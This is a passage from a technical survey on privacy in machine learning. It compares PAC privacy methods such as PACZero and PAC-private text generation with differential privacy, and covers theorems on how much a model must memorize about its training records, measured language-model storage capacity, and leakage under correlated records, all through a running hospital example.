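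*Breaking the Gaussian Barrier* (Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2025) proves that this formula is exact only if the noisy output is Gaussian. Otherwise, the formula overstates the leakage, and the hospital adds more noise than it needs.

Setting the noise separately for each answer isn't safe when a system gives many answers about the same secret, because answers that each reveal almost nothing can together reveal a lot, as with the reused key. *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas, 2026) solves this by tracking what a perfect attacker would believe about S. After each answer, the system updates this belief by Bayes' rule and sets the next answer's noise according to how much the output varies under the updated belief. By the chain rule for mutual information, the total leakage is then at most the sum of the budgets for the individual answers, even if the attacker chooses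 each question after seeing the earlier answers. Earlier methods for this situation either had a total that grew with the square of the number of answers or needed about as much noise as differential privacy.

The system needs a short list of possible secrets and a distribution to draw them from, but a hospital usually has only one data set, which it can't draw again. Zhu and colleagues therefore create the randomness themselves. A hospital using their method would take a pool of notes, called the universe, and form 128 overlapping subsets, placing each note in exactly 64 of them, chosen at random. It would then pick one subset at random, and the secret S is which subset it picked. An attacker who knows every note in the universe still has only a 50% chance of guessing whether a given note is in the chosen subset, and a 1 in 128 chance of guessing the subset.

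Zhu and colleagues tested this by training a classifier on each of the 128 subsets and giving each answer a budget of 2⁻³² nats. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the answers were 87.8% accurate, compared with 95.8% for the same system without noise and 97.4% for a model trained on the whole universe. Noise reduced accuracy more on film reviews, from 85.1% to 69.1%.

They also got around the limit on the number of answers by having the private system label 210,000 public images and training a new model on the most reliable labels. The new model was 91.9% accurate on CIFAR-10. They could publish its weights for unlimited use and still cap the success rate of membership inference at 50.49%, because anything computed from the private answers has the same guarantee.

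### How PACZero trains a model

PACZero protects the weights of a language model as it learns. The researchers used a universe of 1,000 records and 128 subsets. Each training step works as follows:

1. The system picks a random direction in which to move the weights. The direction doesn't depend on the records, so it can be public.
2. For every record in the universe, it measures the model's error after moving the weights slightly forward in that direction and again after moving them slightly backward. The difference between the two errors shows which way is better for that record.
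3. It averages these differences over each of the 128 subsets and keeps only the sign of each average, + or −.
4. If all 128 signs are the same, it releases that sign. If they differ, it passes the chosen subset's sign through a noisy channel, which sometimes flips it.
5. It moves the weights by a preset amount, forward or backward depending on the released sign.

This is called zeroth-order training because it uses only the model's errors, without computing a gradient. Keeping one bit per step makes agreement common, because two subsets that share about half their records rarely have exactly the same average, but their averages often have the same sign.

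A unanimous sign is the same whichever subset the hospital picked, so an attacker who knows the universe could have calculated it in advance and learns nothing from seeing it. Between 13% and 74% of the steps were unanimous, depending on the model and the task.

When the signs differ, the noise depends on how many subsets give each sign. If 90 give + and 38 give −, releasing the chosen subset's sign would reveal 0.61 nats about which subset was chosen. If the hospital spreads a total budget of 0.33 nats evenly over 1,000 steps, this step can reveal only 0.00033 nats. The most accurate channel within this limit releases + about 99.9% of the time, almost regardless of the chosen subset's sign.

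With a budget of zero, the best channel always releases +, the majority sign. The zero-budget version of PACZero does this at every step. Nothing it releases depends on which subset the hospital picked, so I(S;R) = 0 after any number of steps. Therefore, even an attacker who sees the model's weights after every step can't do better than 50% at guessing whether a record was in the chosen subset.

Ertan and colleagues also tried releasing a fair coin toss whenever the signs differed. This has zero leakage too, but the model learns only from the steps where all the signs agree. The majority version scored higher in 14 of 16 experiments, by up to 3.9 points.

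### How well the models perform

The 16 experiments used four models and two tasks, and compared training all the weights with training a small set of added ones. In SST-2, the model judges whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. In SQuAD, it answers a question about a passage, and the F1 score measures how much the words of its answer overlap with those of the correct one. The table gives the scores for training all the weights. "Without privacy" means zeroth-order training on the whole universe for the same number of steps.

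| Model | Task | Before training | PACZero, zero leakage | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | SST-2 | 53.67 | 90.10 | 89.22 |
| OPT-6.7B | SST-2 | 61.24 | 91.63 | 93.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SST-2 | 63.65 | 92.24 | 92.78 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SST-2 | 59.75 | 92.78 | 92.43 |
| OPT-1.3B | SQuAD | 26.91 | 69.56 | 69.83 |
| OPT-6.7B | SQuAD | 36.55 | 77.10 | 75.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SQuAD | 85.18 | 88.39 | 87.51 |
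| Llama-3.1-8B | SQuAD | 64.79 | 87.80 | 89.01 |

In all 16 experiments, the zero-leakage model scored at most 1.95 points below the model trained without privacy, and in seven it scored higher. Larger privacy budgets made little difference. Raising the budget from zero to 0.68 nats never changed the majority-based version's score by more than 1.8 points.

However, the models trained without privacy are a weak baseline. Training OPT-6.7B without privacy for four times as many steps raised its SQuAD score from 75.2 to 83.6. PACZero had been 1.9 points ahead, but with the same extra training it reached only 79.0 (in a single run), 4.6 points behind. On the sentiment task, the longer training barely changed the score of the model without privacy.

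The 2-point gap is also measured against zeroth-order training, so it doesn't include any accuracy a hospital would lose by giving up ordinary, gradient-based fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning usually learns much more per step, because a gradient shows how to adjust every weight at once, while a zeroth-order step tests only one random direction.

At ε = 2, the best differentially private zeroth-order training method scored 82.9 on SQuAD with OPT-6.7B, 5.8 points above PACZero. When these methods had to meet a stricter limit of ε ≤ 1, PACZero did better on the sentiment task with OPT-1.3B. It scored 90.1% with zero leakage, while none of their runs scored above 86.9%.

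### Generating text one token at a time

In *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026) protected a model's answers instead of its weights. They used the same arrangement of 128 overlapping subsets, which they call worlds, drawn from 2,048 Wikipedia articles and 16 canaries (artificial records planted to test for leakage). They kept GPT-2, a small public model, fixed and trained a separate set of added weights for each world. The secret is which world is the real one.

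To produce each token, the public model first lists its 200 most likely candidates. Each of the 128 adapted models then votes for one of them. The system writes the real world's vote as a list with 1 for the chosen token and 0 for the rest, and adds noise to the entries for all tokens that received a vote. It outputs the token with the highest value. The amount of noise depends on how much the worlds' votes differ, weighted by how likely a perfect attacker would think each world is the real one. If all the votes are for the same token, the system adds no noise.

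The worlds were unanimous at 83.4% of the positions tested, and when they disagreed they usually voted for only two different tokens. The researchers measured how often each system predicted the next token of an unseen article correctly:

| System | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Public model | 38.16% |
| Model trained on the whole universe | 43.92% |
| 128 worlds, no noise | 42.81% |
| 128 worlds, 2⁻³² nats per token | 42.44% |

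The private system kept 74% of the 5.8-point gain from fine-tuning. Most of the loss came from training each model on only half of the records. The noise reduced the gain by 0.4 points, which was within the margin of error.

The noise reduces accuracy surprisingly little. At 2⁻³² nats per token, it is typically about 20,000 times as large as the vote, so when the worlds disagree, the system chooses almost at random among the tokens with votes. But in about 70% of these cases, no world voted for the right token. In the rest, the majority's choice was right only 52% of the time, so following it would have been little better than choosing at random.

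The guarantee after a million tokens is easy to check. The total budget is

1,000,000 × 2⁻³² ≈ 0.000233 nats

For a prior of 50% and a small budget, KL(p ‖ ½) is close to 2(p − ½)². Setting this equal to the budget gives

p ≈ ½ + √(0.000233/2) ≈ 0.5108

so membership inference can't succeed more than 51.08% of the time. Because there are only 128 worlds, the researchers could also estimate the actual leakage from the perfect attacker's remaining uncertainty. In tests with larger budgets, between 2⁻²⁴ and 2⁻¹⁶ nats per token, it was about 17% of the total budget, probably because the system charges the same amount for every token, including unanimous ones that reveal nothing.

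The accuracy scores in the table are for a system in which each world votes for its most likely token. GPT-2 tends to repeat itself when it generates text this way, and the worlds agree on the repeated text, which makes the privacy loss look smaller than it would be for normal writing. To avoid this, the researchers had each world sample its vote, using the same random numbers for all the worlds so that similar models would usually choose the same token. The text was then about as varied as human writing, and the system kept 84% of the gain from fine-tuning. The figures above for the size of the noise, how often the votes included the right token and the actual leakage come from this sampling version.

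They also compared the sampling version with PMixED, a differentially private method that moves the predictions of private models toward those of a public one. Both systems had to keep the success rate of membership inference below 73.1%, the limit for ε = 1. PMixED kept at most 56% of its possible gain over 100 tokens and at most 3% over a million, because it had to divide a fixed budget among more tokens. The PAC-private system kept 98% in both cases. However, the comparison matched the two systems only on membership inference, so they didn't offer equivalent protection.

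### What zero leakage leaves out

In the 90-to-38 vote, PACZero releases + whichever subset the hospital picked, so the sign reveals nothing about that choice. But the sign still depends on what the notes say. Each note is in 64 of the subsets, so changing one could turn 27 of the + signs into −. The vote would then be 63 to 65, and PACZero would release −. PACZero limits how far any record can shift an average, but this doesn't rule out such a change.

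To put this in terms of information, write U for the contents of the universe. An outsider who hasn't seen the notes is uncertain about both U and S, and by the chain rule the release reveals

I(U,S;R) = I(U;R) + I(S;R|U)

PACZero makes the second term zero. The first term, I(U;R), includes everything the model learns from the notes, and the guarantee does not limit it. If I(U;R) were also zero, training on the notes would be useless.

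In the zero-budget version, every training step uses all 1,000 notes, and the final model would be the same whichever subset the hospital had picked. Ordinary fine-tuning on all 1,000 notes would also satisfy I(S;R) = 0, and so would publishing them all, since neither reveals which subset the hospital picked.

PACZero reveals far less than that, but for a different reason. Anyone who knows the starting weights and the public directions can reconstruct the final weights from the released signs. A run of 1,000 steps can therefore carry at most 1,000 bits about the notes, plus a few bits from the choice of settings and stopping point. This also limits learning: 1,000 bits may be enough to adapt a pretrained model to a task it can nearly do already, as in these experiments, but not to teach it much medicine. Yet 1,000 bits could still reveal a lot about patients. If 1% of 1,000 patients have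 HIV, about 81 bits are enough to identify which ones.

Ertan and colleagues' proof assumes an attacker who already knows the universe, and they write that what a release reveals about the universe "is outside the guarantee". They call this distributional leakage and leave open whether someone who sees only the released signs could reconstruct anything about the records. They also point out that zero mutual information isn't equivalent to differential privacy with ε = δ = 0, although both cap membership inference at 50%. A model that met the differential privacy condition would learn nothing from its records.

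The two frameworks make different assumptions about what the attacker knows. In the mutual-information form of differential privacy, the attacker knows every record except one, and the guarantee limits how much the attacker can learn from the release about the contents of that record. In PACZero, the attacker knows the contents of every record and is uncertain only about which ones the hospital picked.

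PACZero's guarantee would suit a case where the records are public and only the selection is sensitive. For example, a research institute might invite a random half of the people on a public register to join a study and want to hide who was invited. A hospital instead needs to keep the notes themselves secret, and its patients don't care which of 128 subsets it picked. Even membership in the universe can be sensitive, as it would be with the family-practice data, where every patient had at least one of six sensitive diagnoses.

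The researchers ran nine membership attacks on the zero-leakage models, and none did better than chance overall. But these attacks tried to distinguish the picked records from the others in the same universe. Training had used both in exactly the same way, so the attacks had no difference to detect.

### A canary that appears anyway

Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani directly tested the difference between hiding membership and hiding content. Their models didn't memorize the canaries on their own. Even a canary repeated 4,096 times in training never became a model's top prediction. The researchers therefore forced memorization by making every world that contained a canary vote for it at the right moment, so the worlds always split 64 to 64.

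In each trial, the system released one token. Without noise, the canary token appeared almost exactly when the real world contained the canary, so an attacker could tell the two cases apart nearly every time. With a budget of 2⁻¹⁶ nats, the results for the two canaries tested were:

| | Canary token appeared |
|---|---|
| Real world contained the canary | 48.9% to 51.3% of trials |
| Real world did not contain it | 50.6% to 51.2% of trials |

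The differences were too small to distinguish from chance. The output no longer revealed whether the canary was in the real world's training data, but the canary token still appeared about half the time. The noise had made it appear even in trials where the real world's training data did not include it, because other worlds had voted for it.

The researchers conclude that their method protects against membership inference but doesn't stop memorized text from appearing, and that "a deployment that needs content guarantees needs a separate mechanism". Their system does block tokens outside the public model's 200 candidates, so canaries made of very unlikely tokens could never appear. But a diagnosis is usually a common word, which this filter would often let through.

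One token can be enough to harm a patient. Suppose a model completes a sentence about a patient's diagnosis with "HIV" half the time if the patient has HIV, and 1% of the time otherwise. An outsider who starts from the general rate of 1% and sees "HIV" once would raise their estimate that the patient has HIV to about 34%. Even so, the leakage about the choice of world could be almost zero.

A long passage would be harder to extract in this way. If 64 worlds had memorized a 50-token passage and each token had an even chance of appearing, the whole passage would appear about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. But this protection disappears if all the worlds have memorized the same text. The family-practice patients had about 14 notes each. If the hospital assigned each note to worlds separately, the chance that a given world contained none of a patient's 14 notes would be 1 in 16,384, so the chance that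 all 128 worlds contained at least one would be over 99%. If every note mentioned the patient's diagnosis and the models memorized it, the vote would be unanimous. The system would then release the diagnosis without any noise and measure the leakage as zero.

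## Whether accurate learning requires information about individual records

The methods in the previous sections either reduce accuracy or leave the content of the notes unprotected. A better method could avoid both problems only if a model can be accurate without keeping information about individual records. Researchers have proved that this is impossible for some tasks, so no method can give the hospital both zero leakage and full utility on them.

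### Conditions that appear once

Most real data has a few common kinds of example and a long tail of rare ones. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that an accurate model has to memorize this tail, including parts that turn out to be useless.

Suppose half of all patients have one of 5,000 uncommon conditions, each affecting one patient in 10,000. The other half have one of 500,000 very rare conditions, each affecting one in a million. A hospital trains a model on 10,000 patients to predict which drug will work, and knowing the right drug for one condition doesn't help predict the right drug for another. On average, about 1,840 of the uncommon conditions and 4,950 of the very rare ones appear exactly once in the data.

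Those 1,840 uncommon conditions will account for 18.4% of future patients, so the model should memorize what worked for them. The 4,950 very rare ones will account for only 0.5%, so leaving them out would barely reduce its accuracy. But when a condition has appeared only once, nobody can tell which kind it is. To do well on the 18.4%, the model has to memorize the outcomes of all 6,790 patients, even though most of those outcomes will almost never be useful.

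Feldman proves a general version. If τ is the expected frequency of a subgroup that appeared exactly once in the training data, a learner's error rate exceeds the lowest achievable rate by at least τ times the number of once-seen examples it gets wrong. In one case he works through, there are 50,000 examples and 50,000 subgroups, and the i-th most common subgroup has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subgroup. A learner that can't memorize them has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than that of the best possible learner, which is about 15% when there are ten equally common labels.

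The same reasoning applies to mistakes in the data. If a note names the wrong drug and no similar note contradicts it, the model has to learn the wrong drug too.

Feldman measures label memorization as the probability that the model gives the recorded label for a training example, minus the probability that it does so when trained without that example. Differential privacy limits this difference, so a strongly private model has to do badly on rare kinds of examples. Feldman cites private image classifiers that scored 98% on handwritten digits, compared with 99.2% for the same models without privacy, and 82.7% on house numbers, compared with 92.8%. In later experiments, he and Chiyuan Zhang found test images that a model classified correctly only if its training data included one particular, similar-looking image.

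But a label may be just the name of a drug. If a model could tell which parts of the note mattered, it could store that one word and discard the rest.

### Irrelevant details

*When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) shows that accurate learning sometimes requires a model to retain information about individual records. In one of the paper's tasks, each record lists d yes-or-no facts about a patient. The patient's condition fixes a few of these facts, and the rest are set by coin tosses. If the model has seen only one patient with a condition, it can't distinguish the facts fixed by the condition from the random ones. Its best way to recognize another patient with that condition is to compare all d facts, so it has to retain them all.

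Let W be a full description of the population, including every pattern worth learning. Brown and colleagues prove that for any number of records n and any length d, there are tasks in which every learner with close to the lowest possible error satisfies

I(D;θ|W) ≥ c·nd

for some constant c above zero. The whole data set contains at most about nd bits, so the weights hold a fixed share of everything in it. Conditioning on W removes whatever the weights reveal about the population in general. The remaining information is about these particular records, and someone who knew W would have no use for it.

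Their proof is easiest to follow for a second task, a simplified form of language modeling. Each subgroup has a secret reference string of d random bits. A record is one of these strings cut off at a random point, with each remaining bit flipped with probability q. Given the beginning of a new string from a known subgroup, the model has to predict the next bit.

The proof treats the weights as a message from Alice, who has the training data, to Bob, who has the new string. Suppose Alice has only one string from Bob's subgroup.

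1. Bob's best guess for the next bit is the bit at the same position in Alice's string. To be as accurate as possible, he has to recover that bit from the weights.
2. Alice doesn't know which position Bob will need, so the weights have to let him recover any of them. If he gets a bit wrong with probability η, his remaining uncertainty about it is at most h(η), by a standard result called Fano's inequality. The weights therefore hold at least 1 − h(η) bits about each position.
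3. Alice's noisy string carries only 1 − h(q) bits per position about the reference string. The other h(q) − h(η) bits must be about the random flips in her one record.

As the model's accuracy approaches the best possible, η approaches zero, and the weights reveal nearly every flip in every string that is the only one of its kind.

For example, with 1,000 equally common subgroups, 1,000 records, reference strings of 10,000 bits and a 10% chance of a flip, about 368 records are the only ones from their subgroups. By the theorem, the weights of an optimal model hold at least 853,000 bits about the flips, or an average of 853 bits (591 nats) per record. Because records are independent given W, an observer who knew W and all the other records would learn at least that much about the average record from the weights. Under ε-differential privacy, this leakage can't exceed ε nats, so ε would have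 to be at least about 590, which is too large to give any meaningful protection.

The requirement weakens quickly if the hospital accepts slightly more error. The theorem requires 723,000 bits at 0.1 percentage points above the minimum error, 82,000 at 1 point above, and none beyond about 1.2 points. Ignoring the 368 strings would add 5.9 points of error. So the theorem rules out combining perfect privacy with the best accuracy, but it allows a compromise in which the model keeps a blurred version of each rare record.

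PACZero's zero leakage doesn't contradict any of this, because its guarantee doesn't cover the contents of the records.

### Trading data for memorization

Both arguments depend on subgroups that appear only once in the training data. With more examples of each subgroup, a model could learn what they have in common and average out the details peculiar to each record. In *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) calculate how quickly the need for information about individual records falls as the number of examples grows.

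Their proof starts from the data-processing inequality. A model knows about a new patient only through its training records, so I(X_new;θ) ≤ I(D;θ). If new and old patients resemble each other only weakly, a stronger version holds:

I(X_new;θ) ≤ r·I(D;θ)

for some r well below one. A model that can recognize new patients with a condition must have some minimum amount of information about them. Dividing that minimum by r gives the information it must have about the training records. Feldman and colleagues then subtract the part that is about W.

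In their main example, a record consists of d measurements, each of which has a correlation λ with a hidden pattern for the condition. The model has to distinguish patients with the condition from everyone else, with an error rate of at most α. After training on n patients with the condition, its weights must satisfy

I(D;θ|W) ≥ (1 − λ²)/(λ⁴n) × (1 − 2α) log₂((1 − α)/α)

With λ = 0.2, the measurements of two patients with the condition have a correlation of only 0.04, but 10,000 such measurements are enough to recognize the second patient from the first. For an error rate of 10%, the formula gives these minimums:

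| Training patients with the condition | Total information about their records | Average per patient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 bits | 1,500 bits |
| 10 | 150 bits | 15 bits |
| 100 | 15 bits | 0.15 bits |

The minimum total is inversely proportional to n, and the minimum average per patient is inversely proportional to n². Simple algorithms come close to these minimums when n is below about √d.

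Other tasks require less information about individual records. When the measurements are yes-or-no facts, the required information drops to almost nothing once n exceeds roughly √d log d. A majority vote on each fact then recovers the pattern itself, and any other large group of patients would have given the same result. In the task with a few fixed facts per condition, each additional patient divides the required information by about four.

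This helps with common conditions, but a hospital can't get more patients with a rare one. Collecting more data from the whole population also has limited benefit. If there are k equally common conditions and the number of records grows from k to k log k, almost no condition appears only once, and the theorem of Brown and colleagues no longer shows that an accurate model must keep information about the records. But Feldman and colleagues prove that it must still keep about as much information as the whole data set contains, up to logarithmic factors. In real data with many rare conditions, a larger data set would also include new conditions that appear only once.

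### Do the proofs apply to language models?

Researchers designed these tasks to make the proofs work, and the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) calls it unclear whether the results carry over to more typical data. The most doubtful assumption is that subgroups are independent. Rare diseases share symptoms and mechanisms with common ones, so a model can often learn part of what it needs from patients with other diseases. Brown and colleagues accept that independence is a significant simplification for language, but expect weaker versions of their results to hold without it. That seems plausible for medicine too, since a doctor who has seen one case of a new drug reaction can't be sure which details mattered.

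Prior knowledge also reduces the need for information about individual records. A learner given W in advance could ignore the data, and its weights would reveal nothing about the records. A model pretrained on public medical textbooks needs the notes only for what the textbooks leave out. But those gaps are the reason for training on the notes, and they are probably largest for rare cases.

In these tasks, a model that holds this information in its weights also reveals it through its answers. The theorem of Brown and colleagues applies to a model in any form, including a list of its answers to every possible question, so that list must contain the information too. To reveal less, the hospital could limit the number of questions or accept less accurate answers. Brown and colleagues also trained simple classifiers and neural networks on artificial data of this kind, then attacked them using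 only their answers. On average, the attacks recovered over 97% of the bits in records that were the only ones of their kind.

Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025), in *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*, argue that memorization isn't necessary for good generalization. They measure memorization differently: an observer sees each training record next to an unused one and tries to tell which is which. For any learner, they construct another that compresses the weights, doesn't memorize in this sense and has a similar generalization error. They define generalization error as the gap between a model's error on new data and its error on the training data. A model that learned nothing would have no gap, so a similar gap doesn't guarantee similar accuracy. Their argument also concerns convex problems, which are much simpler than training a language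 model.

Many useful tasks, such as estimating a recovery rate from a count, need very little information about any one person. Some of what real models memorize is also avoidable. In *TRAP* (2026), models fine-tuned on medical cases leaked less at smaller learning rates, even when they fitted the training data equally well.

### How much a language model can store

The proofs give minimums for how much a model must store about its training records on artificial tasks, while researchers have measured the maximum for real models. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-style models on sequences of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each sequence has 64 × 11 = 704 bits of entropy, and there are no patterns to learn. A model that gives a sequence probability p can encode it in −log₂ p bits, so any saving below 704 bits is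 information the model stored about that sequence during training.

As the researchers added sequences, the total amount stored rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per weight in models with 100,000 to 20 million weights. Using 32-bit instead of 16-bit weights raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per weight. These figures are lower bounds on capacity, since the models might store more with better training.

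The number of bits a model stores per weight depends on the material. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits for artificial facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) finds about 0.8 bits for random labels. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) repeated the random-sequence test on LoRA adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a pretrained model and trained while the original weights stay fixed. The adapters stored 2 to 3.4 bits per trained weight, compared with 3.95 when the researchers trained the whole model.

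For real text, Morris and colleagues took the information a model held about its training texts and subtracted what a reference model trained on much more data could predict. The remainder, which was specific to the training texts, grew with the amount of training data until it filled the model's capacity. With still more data, it shrank and the models began to learn general patterns. On large data sets without duplicates, the models completed training texts no more often than unseen ones.

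Membership inference became harder too. The researchers fitted a formula to their small models and tested it on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. A simple membership test scored 96 (50 is guessing) with 19 million training sequences and 55 with 171 million, both close to the predictions. The formula also predicts that the test fails for the average record once a model has seen more than about 100 tokens per weight, as current models have. But in some of the smaller experiments, the test scored 97 even though the researchers couldn't extract a single text.

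### What average capacity means for one patient

If records are independent given W, the amounts that the weights reveal about each record separately can't add up to more than the model's capacity:

Σ I(Xᵢ;θ|W) ≤ I(D;θ|W) ≤ capacity

Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it can store 28.8 billion bits, an average of about 0.2 bits per 100 training tokens. But the same capacity could hold 17 million random 100-token notes in full, at 1,661 bits each, and nothing about the others. The limit therefore rules out memorizing all the training data, but a patient can't use it to tell whether the model memorized their notes.

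It doesn't limit leakage to well-informed observers either, since a single XOR bit can reveal one patient's status to someone who knows everyone else's.

In fine-tuning, even the average capacity per record gives little assurance of privacy. Tan and colleagues estimate that a typical adapter for a model with 7 billion weights has 40 million weights and can hold at least 80 million bits. Divided among the 26,948 family-practice patients, that is nearly 3,000 bits each. Recording which of them had HIV would take about 2,200 bits in total, less than the average capacity for one patient.

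Tan and colleagues also measured how much information an adapter stores about a particular secret. They fine-tuned a small model for three passes over 2,000 questions about invented personnel records. Among the answers they planted random eight-digit numbers, each containing 26.4 bits of information.

| Appearances of the number in the data | Bits stored, out of 26.4 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 |
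| 16 | 23.8 |

After one appearance, the model typically assigned the right number a probability of only about one in 4 million, about 23 times that of a random guess. After 16 appearances, the probability was about one in six. The family-practice patients had about 14 notes each, so a number that appears in all of a patient's notes would be close to the 16-appearance case.

None of this storage helped with the main task, in which the model could read the answers from the questions. When the researchers trained the same adapter by reinforcement learning, it also answered every ordinary question correctly but stored none of the secrets. Reinforcement learning rewards answers that the model already produces, and the model almost never guessed a secret. The method can therefore work only for tasks that the model sometimes does correctly before training, and it wouldn't teach the model a fact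 found only in the notes.

### Memorization rates in larger models

For larger models, researchers usually report how often a model reproduces training text when they prompt it with the preceding passage. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports earlier estimates of 0.1% to 10% of training sequences, and notes that text may be in the model even if an attempt to extract it fails.

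*A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) compares several families of open models. Within a family, larger models memorized a larger share of their training data. Between families, the share depended on many other factors, and more capable models didn't necessarily memorize a larger share. The share was highest, at nearly 10%, for the code model StarCoder and lowest for the first generation of OLMo, which had more training data than StarCoder or the older Pythia models. However, a model that memorizes a smaller share of a larger data set can still memorize more sequences in total.

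Two recent models for European languages reproduced very little of their training text. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports a test in which the model was given the first halves of 965 training documents, and its continuations mostly differed from the originals. One of the few suspicious cases was a long medical instruction text in Estonian, which had appeared several times in the training data, along with translations into other languages. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), which describes a collection of Portuguese web pages, reports a similar test on a model trained with that collection. In over 99% of samples, the model matched six or fewer consecutive words.

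However, six words can state a diagnosis, and the long-tail argument suggests that the remaining 1% matters most. If the hospital ran this test on one note from each of the 26,948 family-practice patients and got the same result, up to 269 patients could still have longer passages copied from their notes.

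## Whether records are independent and priors are known

The same release can protect patients well or badly, depending on how their records are related and on what its users already know. Arguments about privacy guarantees often mix up three assumptions:

- The hospital knows the joint distribution of the secrets and the data.
- Patients' records are independent of one another.
- The observer has no further side information.

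Knowing the distribution doesn't protect against side information. In the age example, where HIV rates are 1%, 2% and 3% in three equally common age bands, publishing only whether a patient is in the middle band reveals nothing about HIV status by itself. But an observer who already knows the patient isn't in the youngest band will put the chance of HIV at 2% if the patient is in the middle band and at 3% otherwise.

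| Guarantee | Known distribution | Independent records | No further side information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero leakage about a named secret | Needed | Needed if the hospital treats each record separately | Needed |
| Perfect sample privacy | Needed | Needed for the constructions that scale | Needed |
| Differential privacy, as a limit on one record's effect | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
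| Differential privacy, as a limit on what an observer can infer about a person | Not needed | Needed | Needed for facts that link records |
| PAC privacy, as in PACZero | Known, because the hospital makes the random draw itself | Not needed | Needed only for facts about the draw |

Much of the disagreement comes from reading differential privacy in the two different ways shown in the table.

### A private count that leaks nine bits

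Du Pin Calmon and Fawaz prove that differential privacy puts no fixed limit on how much a release reveals about a whole data set when the records are correlated. Their proof uses a count with Laplace noise.

For example, suppose an infection spreads along a valley of 1,023 villages with 100 residents each. It reaches everyone in one village before moving to the next, and it is equally likely to have stopped after any number of villages from 0 to 1,023. The health authority publishes the number of cases among the 102,300 residents, with noise at ε = 0.1.

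The true count is a multiple of 100 and the noise is typically about 10, so an observer can round the published number to the nearest 100. This gives the wrong answer only if the noise is larger than 50, which has a probability of e⁻⁵, or 0.7%. For n people in groups of k, the theorem gives

I(D;R) ≥ (1 − e^(−kε/2)) log₂(1 + n/k) − 1

With ε = 0.1, k = 100 and n = 102,300, this is 0.9933 × 10 − 1, or about 8.9 bits. The true figure is higher, because the proof subtracts a whole bit for the observer's doubt about whether the rounding was correct. Fano's inequality shows that at least 9.87 of the 10 bits leak. Since the infection reached the villages in a known order, the observer can also work out who had it. More bits would leak at the same ε if the valley were longer.

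Defenders of differential privacy reply that this is knowledge about the group, and that no single resident's participation revealed it. If one resident had withheld their record, the count would have changed by one, and the observer would still have rounded it to the same hundred. Someone who knew all the other records would learn nothing new about the last one from the release, because the neighbors' records already determine it.

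*Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (2017) quotes several papers that say differential privacy assumes independent records, but it treats the definition as a statement about cause and effect instead. Saeidian and colleagues (2023) summarize this view as holding that an inference about a person is a breach only if including that person's data caused it.

The same 2023 paper shows that both sides describe the same condition. An algorithm satisfies ε-differential privacy exactly when an observer who knows every record but one can never see an output that multiplies the probability of any value of the remaining record by more than e^ε, whatever the distribution. This is equivalent to requiring the same limit for an observer who knows none of the other records, under every distribution with independent records. So the definition doesn't assume that records are independent, but people who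 use it as a limit on inference are making that assumption.

Independence is also a stronger assumption than it sounds. If an observer doesn't know whether a coin's bias is 0.4 or 0.6, the tosses are correlated for that observer, because each toss is evidence about the bias and therefore about the other tosses. Patients' outcomes are correlated in the same way for outside doctors who don't yet know how well a treatment works.

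*Evaluating Differential Privacy on Correlated Datasets Using Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (Saeidian, Oechtering and Skoglund, 2025) proves that, for any ε, some differentially private count of correlated records has an output that reveals nearly as much about one record as publishing that record would. In a version of the paper's example, the first of 1,001 people has a 1% chance of an infection. With probability 1 in 1,000, everyone else has the same status as that person, and otherwise the other statuses are close to random. At ε = 0.1, a published infection count near 1,001 raises the first person's chance of infection from 1% to almost 100%.

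That output would appear only about once in 100,000 releases, so it hardly affects the average leakage. The example still shows that the correlation can be weak. The proof holds even if the chance that everyone matches shrinks as any fixed power of the number of people.

### No free lunch

In the university lecture *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy*, Machanavajjhala (2012) explains a theorem he published with Daniel Kifer the year before. Under the theorem's very weak definition of usefulness, a release has some use if there are k data sets that its user can tell apart with high probability. If that probability is above 1 − γ, then for any sensitive question with k possible answers, there is a distribution of the data under which all k answers are equally likely before the release, but an attacker who sees the release guesses the right one with probability above 1 − γ.

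The antibiotic example shows how this can happen. The hospital publishes the number of recoveries among 1,000 patients with noise at ε = 0.1. Suppose an attacker thinks that either 800 patients recovered and a certain patient has HIV, or 500 recovered and the patient doesn't, with both equally likely. The attacker can tell which is true by checking whether the published number is above 650, and will be wrong about once in 6.5 million releases.

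Dwork and Naor needed a specially made clue for their impossibility result, while the attacker here needs only an unusual prior. The hospital could rule out every such case by making the release nearly the same for any two data sets, but a count would then need noise comparable to the total number of patients.

The harmful distribution in the theorem need not be realistic. In the antibiotic example it isn't, because one patient's HIV status doesn't determine whether an antibiotic works. But side information can create strong correlations in ordinary data. Machanavajjhala gives the example of a two-by-two table with counts of 2, 2, 2 and 8, where the exact row and column totals are already public. Laws or contracts often require organizations to publish such totals.

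If a hospital adds separate noise to each of the four counts, an observer can estimate the largest one in four ways, such as using its own noisy value or subtracting the noisy value beside it from the exact row total. Averaging the four estimates halves the typical error. If exact totals linked k counts in this way, the error would fall by a factor of √k, and an observer could recover the whole table if k were large enough.

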